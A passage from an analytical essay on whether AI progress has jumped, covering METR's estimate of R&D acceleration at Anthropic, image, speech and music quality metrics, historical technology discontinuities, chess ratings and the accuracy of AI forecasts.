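In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos's hacking ability and found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The jump in exploitation was real, but a single skill can easily move further from its trend than an average over many tests.

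The next large departure from the reasoning trend came in the autumn. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, almost exactly on the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from before either release, predicted 167.9 for that date. The difference of about 6 points is a little over five months of progress at 14 points a year. Fable 5.2's score was right at the upper limit of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, and a new record should exceed that limit only about one time in twenty.

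Epoch AI changed its scoring method that same month, so the new score and the old trend line are not strictly comparable. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. That is less than a month of progress, so the scoring change probably explains little of Fable 5.2's lead. They call Fable 5.2's score notable but add that it is a single data point.

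### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether progress accelerated a second time comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute and staffing, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

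| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

After one year at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have been about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend. At 1.4 times the old rate it would have been about five months ahead, and at 1.1 times about one month. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

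METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of its acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

Unreleased models help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the recent internal models rule out that reading, and notes that they raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

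METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, so without AI's help, progress would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. It thinks other factors probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025, and it says the whole estimate is substantially uncertain.

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in the researchers' productivity, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If growth in compute supplies half of normal progress and stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

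Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

so tripling the rate with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra's range is four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, the speed-up has to grow over time just to sustain the faster pace, and Cotra's final guess is about ten.

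Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. But people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but self-assessments may not have.

Outsiders cannot check METR's central conclusion. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.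 METR's judgement deserves some weight because it took no payment for the work and was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. However, the public evidence alone is compatible with a fairly small acceleration.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

nostalgebraist (2024) offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that was still running in November 2026. The acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then held most of the records. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its rate of improvement once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Coding agents cannot explain OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not yet good enough in 2024.

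Epoch AI's public scores support the description of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then gained 24.4 points a year until Fable 5.2, which is 1.9 times as fast. This comparison uses only three models and ignores the change in scoring method, but it shows that the speed-up does not depend on Anthropic's private tests.

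The catch-up explanation would also explain the 1.4 figure, since developers who had already switched to reasoning would have had less room to speed up. It has more trouble explaining the pace Anthropic has reached. A company that catches up should slow down as it reaches the front, unless its underlying rate was higher all along. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company accelerated, and that this is why it still is.

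The two explanations predict different paths for the best ECI score overall. If Anthropic has merely overtaken OpenAI with the same one-off speed-up, the record should rise somewhat faster than before, without accelerating further. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep climbing. From June to November 2026 the record rose at about 27 points a year, nearly twice the reasoning trend, but that figure depends on just two new records, and the slow summer before them inflates it.

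### Curves that may flatten

Other critics doubt that the fast trend will last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) models progress as the sum of two curves, one for the base abilities a model gets from predicting text and one for reasoning. Each curve may be S-shaped and eventually flatten. If one starts to rise as the other levels off, their sum can look like one long acceleration.

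An S-shaped curve is hard to recognise from its early part. In the standard version,

growth rate = k × (1 − share of the ceiling already reached)

where k is the initial rate. A quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of the initial rate, which nobody could distinguish from an exponential in noisy data. Only around the halfway point, where the growth rate has dropped by half, does the slowdown become obvious. Several years of steady growth are therefore weak evidence against a ceiling.

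Nine months later, the records had risen above the reasoning trend. This is evidence against an early flattening, although the ECI and time horizons are different scales, and a slowdown on one may not show up on the other. If AI-assisted research has begun to contribute, it could also add a third curve before the second flattens.

### Mathematics, code and ordinary work

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study mostly cover mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation, because it covers well-specified tasks.

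None of these series measures the quality of a model's stories or how natural it sounds in conversation, so the acceleration since 2024 may be of little help in a dispute about imitation of human work. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model with an ECI score 12 points lower. Better reasoning therefore brought no obvious gain in passing for human, though the tests differed in length.

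The technology writer Ramez Naam has compared METR's time horizons with company data on real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and definite criteria for success. Workers often have to figure out what the task is, ask colleagues for missing information and notice when the goal has changed, so a longer time horizon on METR's tasks does not necessarily mean an equal improvement at work.

Employers also need more than a 50% success rate. If β is 1 in the formula for time horizons, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to 80 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to seven minutes. If β stays the same as models improve, an employer who insists on 99% would see the same tenfold yearly growth in task length as METR, but would have to wait about two years longer for a model that can do a 12-hour job at that success rate.

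## Image, music and speech quality over time

Generated images, speech and music can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers compare their statistics with those of real examples or ask people which examples they prefer. The record of scores is long for images, shorter for speech and very patchy for music.

### Image records since 2018

The standard automatic measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program feeds tens of thousands of generated pictures to Inception-v3, an image classifier from 2015, which turns each one into 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. The program does the same with real photographs and compares the two sets:

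FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Here μ is the average of each set and Σ is its covariance, which measures how the numbers vary together. With only one number per picture, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID is better, and zero means the averages and covariances match exactly.

The longest series uses photographs from ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collected many of the scores up to 2024, and *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) re-scored recent systems with one program. The table also includes the scores that ADM's and MDT's developers reported.

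| Released | System | Type | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | BigGAN | GAN | 6.95 |
| May 2021 | ADM with guidance | Diffusion | 4.59 |
| December 2021 | LDM | Diffusion | 3.60 |
| February 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.30 |
| December 2022 | DiT | Diffusion | 2.27 |
| March 2023 | MDT | Diffusion | 1.79 |
| October 2024 | REPA | Diffusion | 1.42 |
| October 2025 | RAE | Diffusion | 1.16 |
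| April 2026 | pMF-H, tuned to lower FID | Single-pass | 0.72 |

From BigGAN to LDM, the record fell by about 18% a year. At that rate, the drop from 3.60 to 2.30 would have taken 2.2 years, but StyleGAN-XL achieved it two months after LDM. That put it about two years ahead of the exponential trend, or about one year ahead of a linear one. This is the largest lead over trend in the table, and it came from a GAN rather than a diffusion model.

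Some of the step may come from how FID is calculated rather than from better pictures. StyleGAN-XL trained with help from networks that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, as had Inception-v3, the network used to calculate FID. Researchers at Aalto University and Nvidia showed in 2022 that such help can lower FID without improving the pictures.

A narrow comparison can make an ordinary advance look like a leap. Tian and colleagues report that their model, VAR, cut the FID of autoregressive image generators from 18.65 to 1.73. These generators predict a picture piece by piece, as a language model predicts text. Other autoregressive models had already reached 3.04 by discarding their worst pictures, and MDT, a diffusion model, had reached 1.79 a year earlier.

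BigGAN itself may have been a bigger jump than anything after it. There are too few earlier scores at 256×256 pixels to tell, but GAN researchers had been using smaller ImageNet pictures and the Inception Score, which is higher when pictures are varied and easy to classify. The record rose from 28.5 in October 2016 to 52.5 in May 2018. Four months later, BigGAN scored 166.5, about seven years ahead of a linear trend through those two points and two and a half years ahead of an exponential one. Part of this lead came from truncation, a sampling method that reduces variety to improve quality. Without it, BigGAN scored 98.8, which was one to three years ahead, depending on the trend. Its developers had mainly scaled up existing methods by training larger networks on larger batches of pictures.

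### When a lower FID stopped meaning better pictures

Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for real photographs that were not in the training set. Several generators now score lower, but people in the team's experiment still preferred real photographs to pictures from the best generator.

The April 2026 record shows how far the two can diverge. Developers had long used FID only to evaluate finished models, because calculating it takes about 50,000 pictures, too many to process at every training step. Yang and colleagues maintained running averages over recent pictures so they could train generators to lower FID directly. They retrained one generator, JiT-H, to make each picture in a single pass, and its FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72.

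They also measured the same kind of distance with six different image networks and divided each result by the distance for real photographs, so real photographs score 1. JiT-H's average rose from 7.66 to 10.18, which means its images moved further from real photographs overall even as it set an FID record. After another model was trained to match a newer network, its FID got much worse, rising from 3.31 to 7.71, but it drew objects with better structure.

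Some of the improvement was real, since people preferred the new pictures to the old ones when the team trained generators on three networks at once. For a small generator, the distance measured by a network not used in training also fell, from 23.3 to 9.8 times that of real photographs. But the best generator at 256×256 pixels still averaged 1.89 across the six networks, so FID greatly understates how much room for improvement remains.

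The best earlier system in the comparison had an FID of 1.01, which would put the new record about a year ahead of trend. That lead means little, because the record-setting team trained for the test. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reached 1.11 in September without training for the test, barely improving on the 1.16 of a year earlier.

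### Ratings from public votes

Arenas measure preference directly. A website shows a visitor two pictures that different models made from the same prompt, hides the models' names and asks which is better. It then calculates ratings like those of chess players:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 242 means winning 80%.

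Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates 165 models on one scale. These were some of the record holders among them:

| Released | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 542 |
| July 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL | 677 |
| September 2023 | DALL·E 3 | 776 |
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3, second version | 915 |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 | 1010 |
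| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 1100 |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | 1171 |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 |

The record rose by about 163 points a year over these four years, but unevenly. GPT Image 1, the model behind ChatGPT's image generation, raised the record by 95 points in four months. That put it three months ahead of the average rate since 2022 and two years ahead of the rate in 2024, when the record rose by only 41 points.

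GPT Image 2 is the most striking case because two arenas rate it differently. *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (Willison, 2026) reports that Sam Altman compared the leap from GPT Image 1 to GPT Image 2 with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-5. On Artificial Analysis' scale, the two image models are 161 points and one year apart, which is exactly the usual pace. GPT Image 2 beat the previous record holder, Google's Nano Banana 2, by 47 points after two months, about one month ahead of that pace.

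GPT Image 2 entered Arena, a rival site, at 1,512, a record 242 points above second place. For comparison, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a 79-point gain over the company's previous model. In Arena's photorealism category that April, DALL·E 3 had 940 points and the best model had 1,266, which implies a gain of about 135 points a year since September 2023. At that rate, the 242-point lead put GPT Image 2 roughly a year and a half ahead of trend.

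A shorter baseline gives an absurd answer. The top overall score was 1,264 in December, according to LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), and 1,270 just before the release. At that pace, a gain of 242 points would take about 14 years, enough to pass AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. Arena had also changed its scoring in between by removing about 15% of prompts as too vague or unsuitable, which raised the ratings of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The same difference in quality can therefore produce a larger gap in points after such a change.

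Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena updated GPT Image 2's score two weeks after the launch to reflect votes from all its users. Much of the lead still seems to have been real. In Arena's late November ranking for art prompts, GPT Image 2 had 1,375 points, and no older model was in the top 15, where the lowest score was 1,258. It therefore led every older model by at least 117 points, which equals eight months or more of progress at the earlier rate.

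The sites may disagree because their prompts differ. Arena's users write their own, and often ask for logos, posters or readable text. According to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026), GPT Image 2 plans the layout and checks the spelling before drawing, which would help most with such requests. This new ability is useful, but it can win votes for a picture that looks no more like a photograph than before.

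Ratings are also relative to the other models in the arena. *Image Generators in the Arena* reports that Midjourney v6 had a rating of 1,176 when Artificial Analysis opened its arena, and its rating is now 874. The gaps between models change too. Artificial Analysis at first rated HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 74 points below GPT Image 2, but by September the gap was 151. Ratings from different dates therefore cannot form a single series, and a gap on any one date is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

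### Speech reached the top of its scale early

Speech researchers usually ask listeners to rate how natural a clip sounds, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and report the average, called the mean opinion score. Good studies also include recordings of real people, which seldom average more than about 4.6.

| System | Its score | Real recordings in the same test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet (2016) | 4.21 | 4.55 | 0.34 |
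| Tacotron 2 (2017) | 4.53 | 4.58 | 0.06 |
| VITS (2021) | 4.43 | 4.46 | 0.03 |
| NaturalSpeech (2022) | 4.56 | 4.58 | 0.02 |

DeepMind's WaveNet, which generated the sound wave one sample at a time, is the best candidate for a jump in quality. In one test, the best older system, which stitched together fragments of recorded speech, scored 3.86, and WaveNet closed half the gap between that system and real speech in a single release. Without earlier scores from a comparable test, we cannot say how many years of earlier progress this equals. By the end of 2017, Google's Tacotron 2 had closed most of the remaining gap, at least for single sentences in one professional speaker's voice.

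Later speech systems could score almost no higher on tests of isolated sentences, although they could do much more, such as copy a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio. These tests do not measure that ability or whether a voice sounds convincing in conversation, where listeners still recognized most cloned voices as fake.

Scores from different studies are not comparable, because listeners judge each clip partly against the others they hear. In 2020, Microsoft researchers tested their own version of Tacotron 2 with a different voice and got 3.70 for it and 4.30 for real recordings, a gap ten times Google's. Side-by-side comparisons can conflict too. Listeners in an earlier test found NaturalSpeech about as good as real recordings, but listeners in a 2023 test preferred a newer system, StyleTTS 2, to NaturalSpeech by 1.07 points and to the recordings by only 0.28. If NaturalSpeech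 matched the recordings, those two numbers should be about equal. The recordings were audiobook sentences, which can sound odd out of context.

Public arenas for comparing speech models opened only in 2024, too late to show whether WaveNet or Tacotron 2 was a jump in quality. Late that year, Kokoro, an open model with 82 million parameters, led one of them. According to its developer, it was trained on under 100 hours of audio, while some of the models it beat used far more, up to a million hours in one case. This suggests that small models can now read short passages well enough that voters choose between them on other differences, such as how pleasant the voice is.

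### Music has no continuous series

The Fréchet audio distance (FAD) adapts FID to sound by replacing Inception-v3 with a network that classifies audio. Again, lower is better. The usual test, MusicCaps, has about 5,500 ten-second clips with descriptions by musicians. Google released it in January 2023 with MusicLM, a model that generated music from such descriptions.

MusicLM had a Fréchet audio distance of 4.0, where lower is better. Riffusion, a hobby project released a month earlier, had 13.4. It generated pictures of sound and converted them into audio. Google's Noise2Music reached 2.1 in February, and Meta's largest MusicGen model scored 3.8 in June. These results cover about six months, and there is no earlier trend to compare them with. Scores for the same system also vary between measurements. Meta's researchers got 14.8 for Riffusion rather than 13.4.

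Automatic distance measures, where lower is meant to be better, can also rank music wrongly. When Meta tested three sizes of MusicGen, the distance rose from 3.1 for the smallest to 3.8 for the largest. Listeners ranked them in the opposite order, rating the smallest 78 out of 100 for overall quality and the largest 85. In Google's listening test, MusicLM won 312 of its 600 comparisons and real music won 472 of its 600, so there was still a clear gap between generated and real music in 2023.

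Neither Jukebox nor the commercial generators fit into this series. Jukebox worked from an artist, a genre and lyrics instead of a description, and took about nine hours to generate a minute of audio. A test on ten-second clips is a poor measure of the complete songs that Suno and Udio produce. Another possible measure is maximum song length, which Suno raised from two minutes in version 3 to four in version 3.5 and eight in version 4.5, but this depends partly on what the company chooses to offer.

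Music generation may well have improved discontinuously between early 2023 and spring 2024, when people without musical training became able to generate a finished song in a minute or two. Jukebox could already generate singing with recognisable words in 2020, so much of the change was in speed, sound quality and convenience. To measure the change, researchers would need to have the same listeners rate songs from Jukebox, MusicLM and several versions of Suno.

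### The strongest case for a jump

Image generation comes closest to showing a discontinuity, partly because it has enough scores to look for one. Three releases stand out from the trend. BigGAN was probably one to seven years ahead, but it came out in 2018. Judges preferred GLIDE to the first DALL·E 87% of the time, which would put it about 330 rating points ahead. At the pace of later years, that is two years of progress in eleven months, or a discontinuity of about one year. GPT Image 2 was between one and 18 months ahead, depending on the arena.

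GLIDE is the strongest case for a jump since 2020 among these, because the two systems compared had used similar training compute and were rated by the same judges. But the estimate of how many years of progress the jump represents relies on a trend that researchers measured only later, with other models and other voters. Jumps of a year or two of progress in image quality are therefore plausible, but none of these series gives good evidence of a ten-year jump.

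## How often other technologies have jumped

The best-supported jumps in generative AI since 2020 are each worth about two years of earlier progress or less. Comparing AI with other technologies is one way to judge whether its progress has been unusually smooth and how surprising a much larger jump would be.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed in jumps. It gathered some by asking on Facebook and Quora, some by offering a reward, and some by searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. It left about fifty suggestions uninvestigated or unfinished, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the price of books. For each new record, a researcher judged whether earlier progress looked more linear or exponential, then extended that trend at its average rate.

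Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 63 events put at least one trend ten years or more ahead. Ten of them produced a jump of over a century that clearly departed from an established trend. Another five, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends too short or erratic for anyone to extend with confidence. AI Impacts gives these sizes for the ten largest:

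| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
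| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power of explosives by weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. But nuclear explosives were not clearly cheaper than conventional ones for the same effect, so a chart of cost might show no jump.

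The record temperature for superconductivity jumped from about 30 kelvin to over 90, a rise that would have taken almost 150 years at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. Progress was also faster after the jump, at 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The count was quick, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

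The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped when aeroplanes passed a threshold in range. Ocean liners had held the record until then, and had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in liner speeds. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Their speed increased along with their range, and by the time one could fly the 1,600 miles or so without stopping, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone following the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming, though the Atlantic record alone gave no warning of it.

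Generative AI may have caused jumps of this kind in the speed and cost of creative work. Image generators could make a picture in seconds or minutes well before their pictures were good enough to use as illustrations. Once they were, the time needed to make an acceptable illustration would have dropped from hours to seconds, even if quality had improved steadily.

### How the curve changes the answer

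The *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest British warships, because there is no long record for ships in general. If warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity. But their tonnage also fits a hyperbola:

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

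With the fitted values of c and d, the expression in brackets reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted size becomes infinite. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most 11 years ahead of this curve, however large it was.

Both curves were poor forecasts. The exponential implied that ships would not normally reach that size until the 23rd century, and the hyperbola implied that they would by 1869, but a ship of greater gross tonnage appeared in 1901. In an independent investigation of the same ship, Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* looked at length instead and found that other ships took 41 years to catch up. Despite its size, the *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure that never filled its holds.

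AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, is the best-known candidate for a jump in AI before the generative boom. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, it mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures, while every other entrant since the contest began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. This put AlexNet three years ahead of trend if the error rate falls linearly, four if it falls exponentially, and six if its reciprocal rises linearly. The last two assumptions are more plausible, since cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. None of the three estimates reaches ten years, and all rest on a trend only two years long.

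### How common jumps are

Twelve of AI Impacts' 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it chose trends that it thought likely to contain jumps. Jumps were more common in trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the six that track something closer to a product's overall performance had two such jumps in total. Builders can often break a record for one feature by sacrificing others, as the designers of the Paris Gun did when they gave up accuracy and payload for range. Broad indexes of AI ability are closer to the measures of overall performance.

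Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had progressed discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a clear jump of over a century, which gave him an estimate of 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

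These are quick judgements by one person with an interest in finding jumps, but AI Impacts' earlier investigations of eight of the 50 technologies provide a partial check. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found clear century-sized jumps in three. That is close to the one-third share he assumed, though seven cases is a very small sample.

He also estimated that big jumps, excluding the printing press, came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. This gives about a 1% chance of a big jump each year for technologies that jump at all, and 0.1% for technologies in general. AI Impacts' trends also averaged 0.1% a year, but the agreement is partly luck, because AI Impacts raised its average by choosing promising trends and lowered it by including millennia in which little happened.

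At 0.1% a year, the chance of a century-sized jump in any one trend in the six and a half years since GPT-3 is about 0.7%. Sempere guessed that AI has a 30% chance of such a jump at some point and that, if one is coming, it has a 2% chance of arriving each year. These figures, which he did not claim to have derived in a principled way, imply a chance of about 4% over the same period. Almost any technology would therefore be expected to go without a century-sized jump over that period, so the absence of one in AI since 2020 is very weak evidence that its progress is especially smooth.

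Base rates for jumps measured in years of progress also transfer badly from slow technologies to fast ones. The record tonnage of British warships rose by about 0.8% a year between 1804 and 1852, a rate at which doubling takes more than 80 years. Training compute for leading language models doubles in about five months. Reaching twice the expected size would therefore count as a jump of more than 80 years for a warship but only about five months for a training run. Ten-year jumps may be rare in AI partly because AI normally progresses so much in ten years.

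One critic of Sempere's estimate objected to the whole exercise, arguing that researchers can make almost anything look continuous if they collect enough data afterwards. Coronavirus cases, for example, followed a smooth curve. The critic thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it.

### Chess

Computer chess improved smoothly by one of these standards and suddenly by the other. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard computers and publishes their Elo ratings, which arenas now also use for image generators. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) puts the historical growth at about 50 points a year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs played at the level of human beginners, about 800 points, in 1957 and passed the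 highest human rating in 2006. The 1957 rating is poorly documented, but the climb clearly took decades.

The public noticed in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's *Deep Blue* credits the machine's strength to "brute force computing power", which let it examine 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had won their previous match, in 1996, by 4 points to 2. For the rematch, IBM doubled the machine's speed and employed a grandmaster full-time to help improve how it judged positions. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* puts the gain from doubling a chess program's hardware at 30 to 60 rating points, or about a year of ordinary progress. Deep Blue scored one and a half points more than it had in 1996, which was enough to win the rematch by 3.5 points to 2.5.

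The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the match drew more than 300 accredited journalists and a *Newsweek* cover story called "The Brain's Last Stand". They add that most computer-chess specialists had not expected Deep Blue to win yet. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and that Deep Blue was not yet better than the best humans. Rated programs took another nine years to pass the top human rating, partly because the Swedish association tested them on ordinary computers.

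The ratings contain one visible jump, about a decade after the match. AI Impacts first dated it to 2007 and put its size at a bit over five years of normal progress, but its *Historic trends in chess AI* later dated it to 2008 and put it at four years. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to faster computers. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, more than two years of normal progress, so new hardware probably explains a good part of the jump.

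A large jump may still have been possible despite this smooth record. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a modern program, would be rated about 3,000 on an ordinary computer from 1997 and could match Kasparov on one from 1994. Rated programs did not reach 3,000 until after 2006. If someone had discovered Stockfish's methods in 1997, ratings would have jumped by about ten years' worth of progress without a supercomputer.

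### Earlier waves of alarm

Soon after ChatGPT's release, the economist Robin Hanson argued that bursts of anxiety about automation had come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, new demonstrations led many people to fear, wrongly, that machines would soon do all human work. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives some of his reasons for expecting the same again. He thought that most innovation consists of many small advances and only occasionally a bigger one, and the current AI boom did not seem to him different from earlier booms.

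One burst every three decades makes only about four since the 1930s, too few for a reliable failure rate. Hanson's pattern also concerns predictions of mass automation, which can be wrong even when the technical advance is real, as it was when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still regard GPT-3 as a jump. His view that this boom resembles earlier ones has also become harder to defend now that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies.

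*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that similarity to past cases is weak evidence without a causal model. Someone judging whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction would work out the effects of the blast, and would ignore the fact that past economic transitions took far longer than an explosion. But they could dismiss that trend as irrelevant only because they already knew how bombs work. The essay accepts that past cases can correct a known bias, such as the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Hanson answered that his critic had appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating how likely a sudden leap is.

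Hanson's answer is somewhat persuasive where nobody has a good causal model, which is still the case for many effects of AI. But a base rate describes how often trends break, and many disputes about AI are about what happens if a trend continues. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, grants that extending a steady line by a year or two often works, but adds that people usually want to know which height on the graph corresponds to an important event. For example, a forecaster in 2019 could not have used a count of past jumps to work out how low a model's loss had to fall before its essays passed for human.

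Past jumps can still suggest which features to look for in generative AI. Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain their jump: a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a sharp rise in spending, a late realisation that such weapons were possible, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. Spending on generative AI has also risen steeply, but over many years. Some skills appear abruptly as models grow, but researchers have found no critical scale at which the overall loss suddenly drops. The late realisation is the closest match, since the transformer would also have brought a larger jump if researchers had discovered it later.

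## How well forecasters predicted the progress

If progress follows trends that forecasters can extrapolate, most of their forecasts should have come true. Since 2016, AI researchers, professional forecasters and OpenAI have made many forecasts, on subjects ranging from the loss of a single model to when a machine would first write a hit song. Forecasts of loss have been very accurate, more so than forecasts of what models would be able to do, though some of the people who made the latter weren't extrapolating a trend.

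### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The most precise forecasts came from a developer predicting its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. Its researchers fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models that they had trained by the same methods. Here C is training compute, c is the floor and b is negative. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which they had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's loss turned out very close to the forecast, although none of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest of them used less than a hundredth as much compute as GPT-3. The forecast spanned about six years' worth of growth in the largest training runs.

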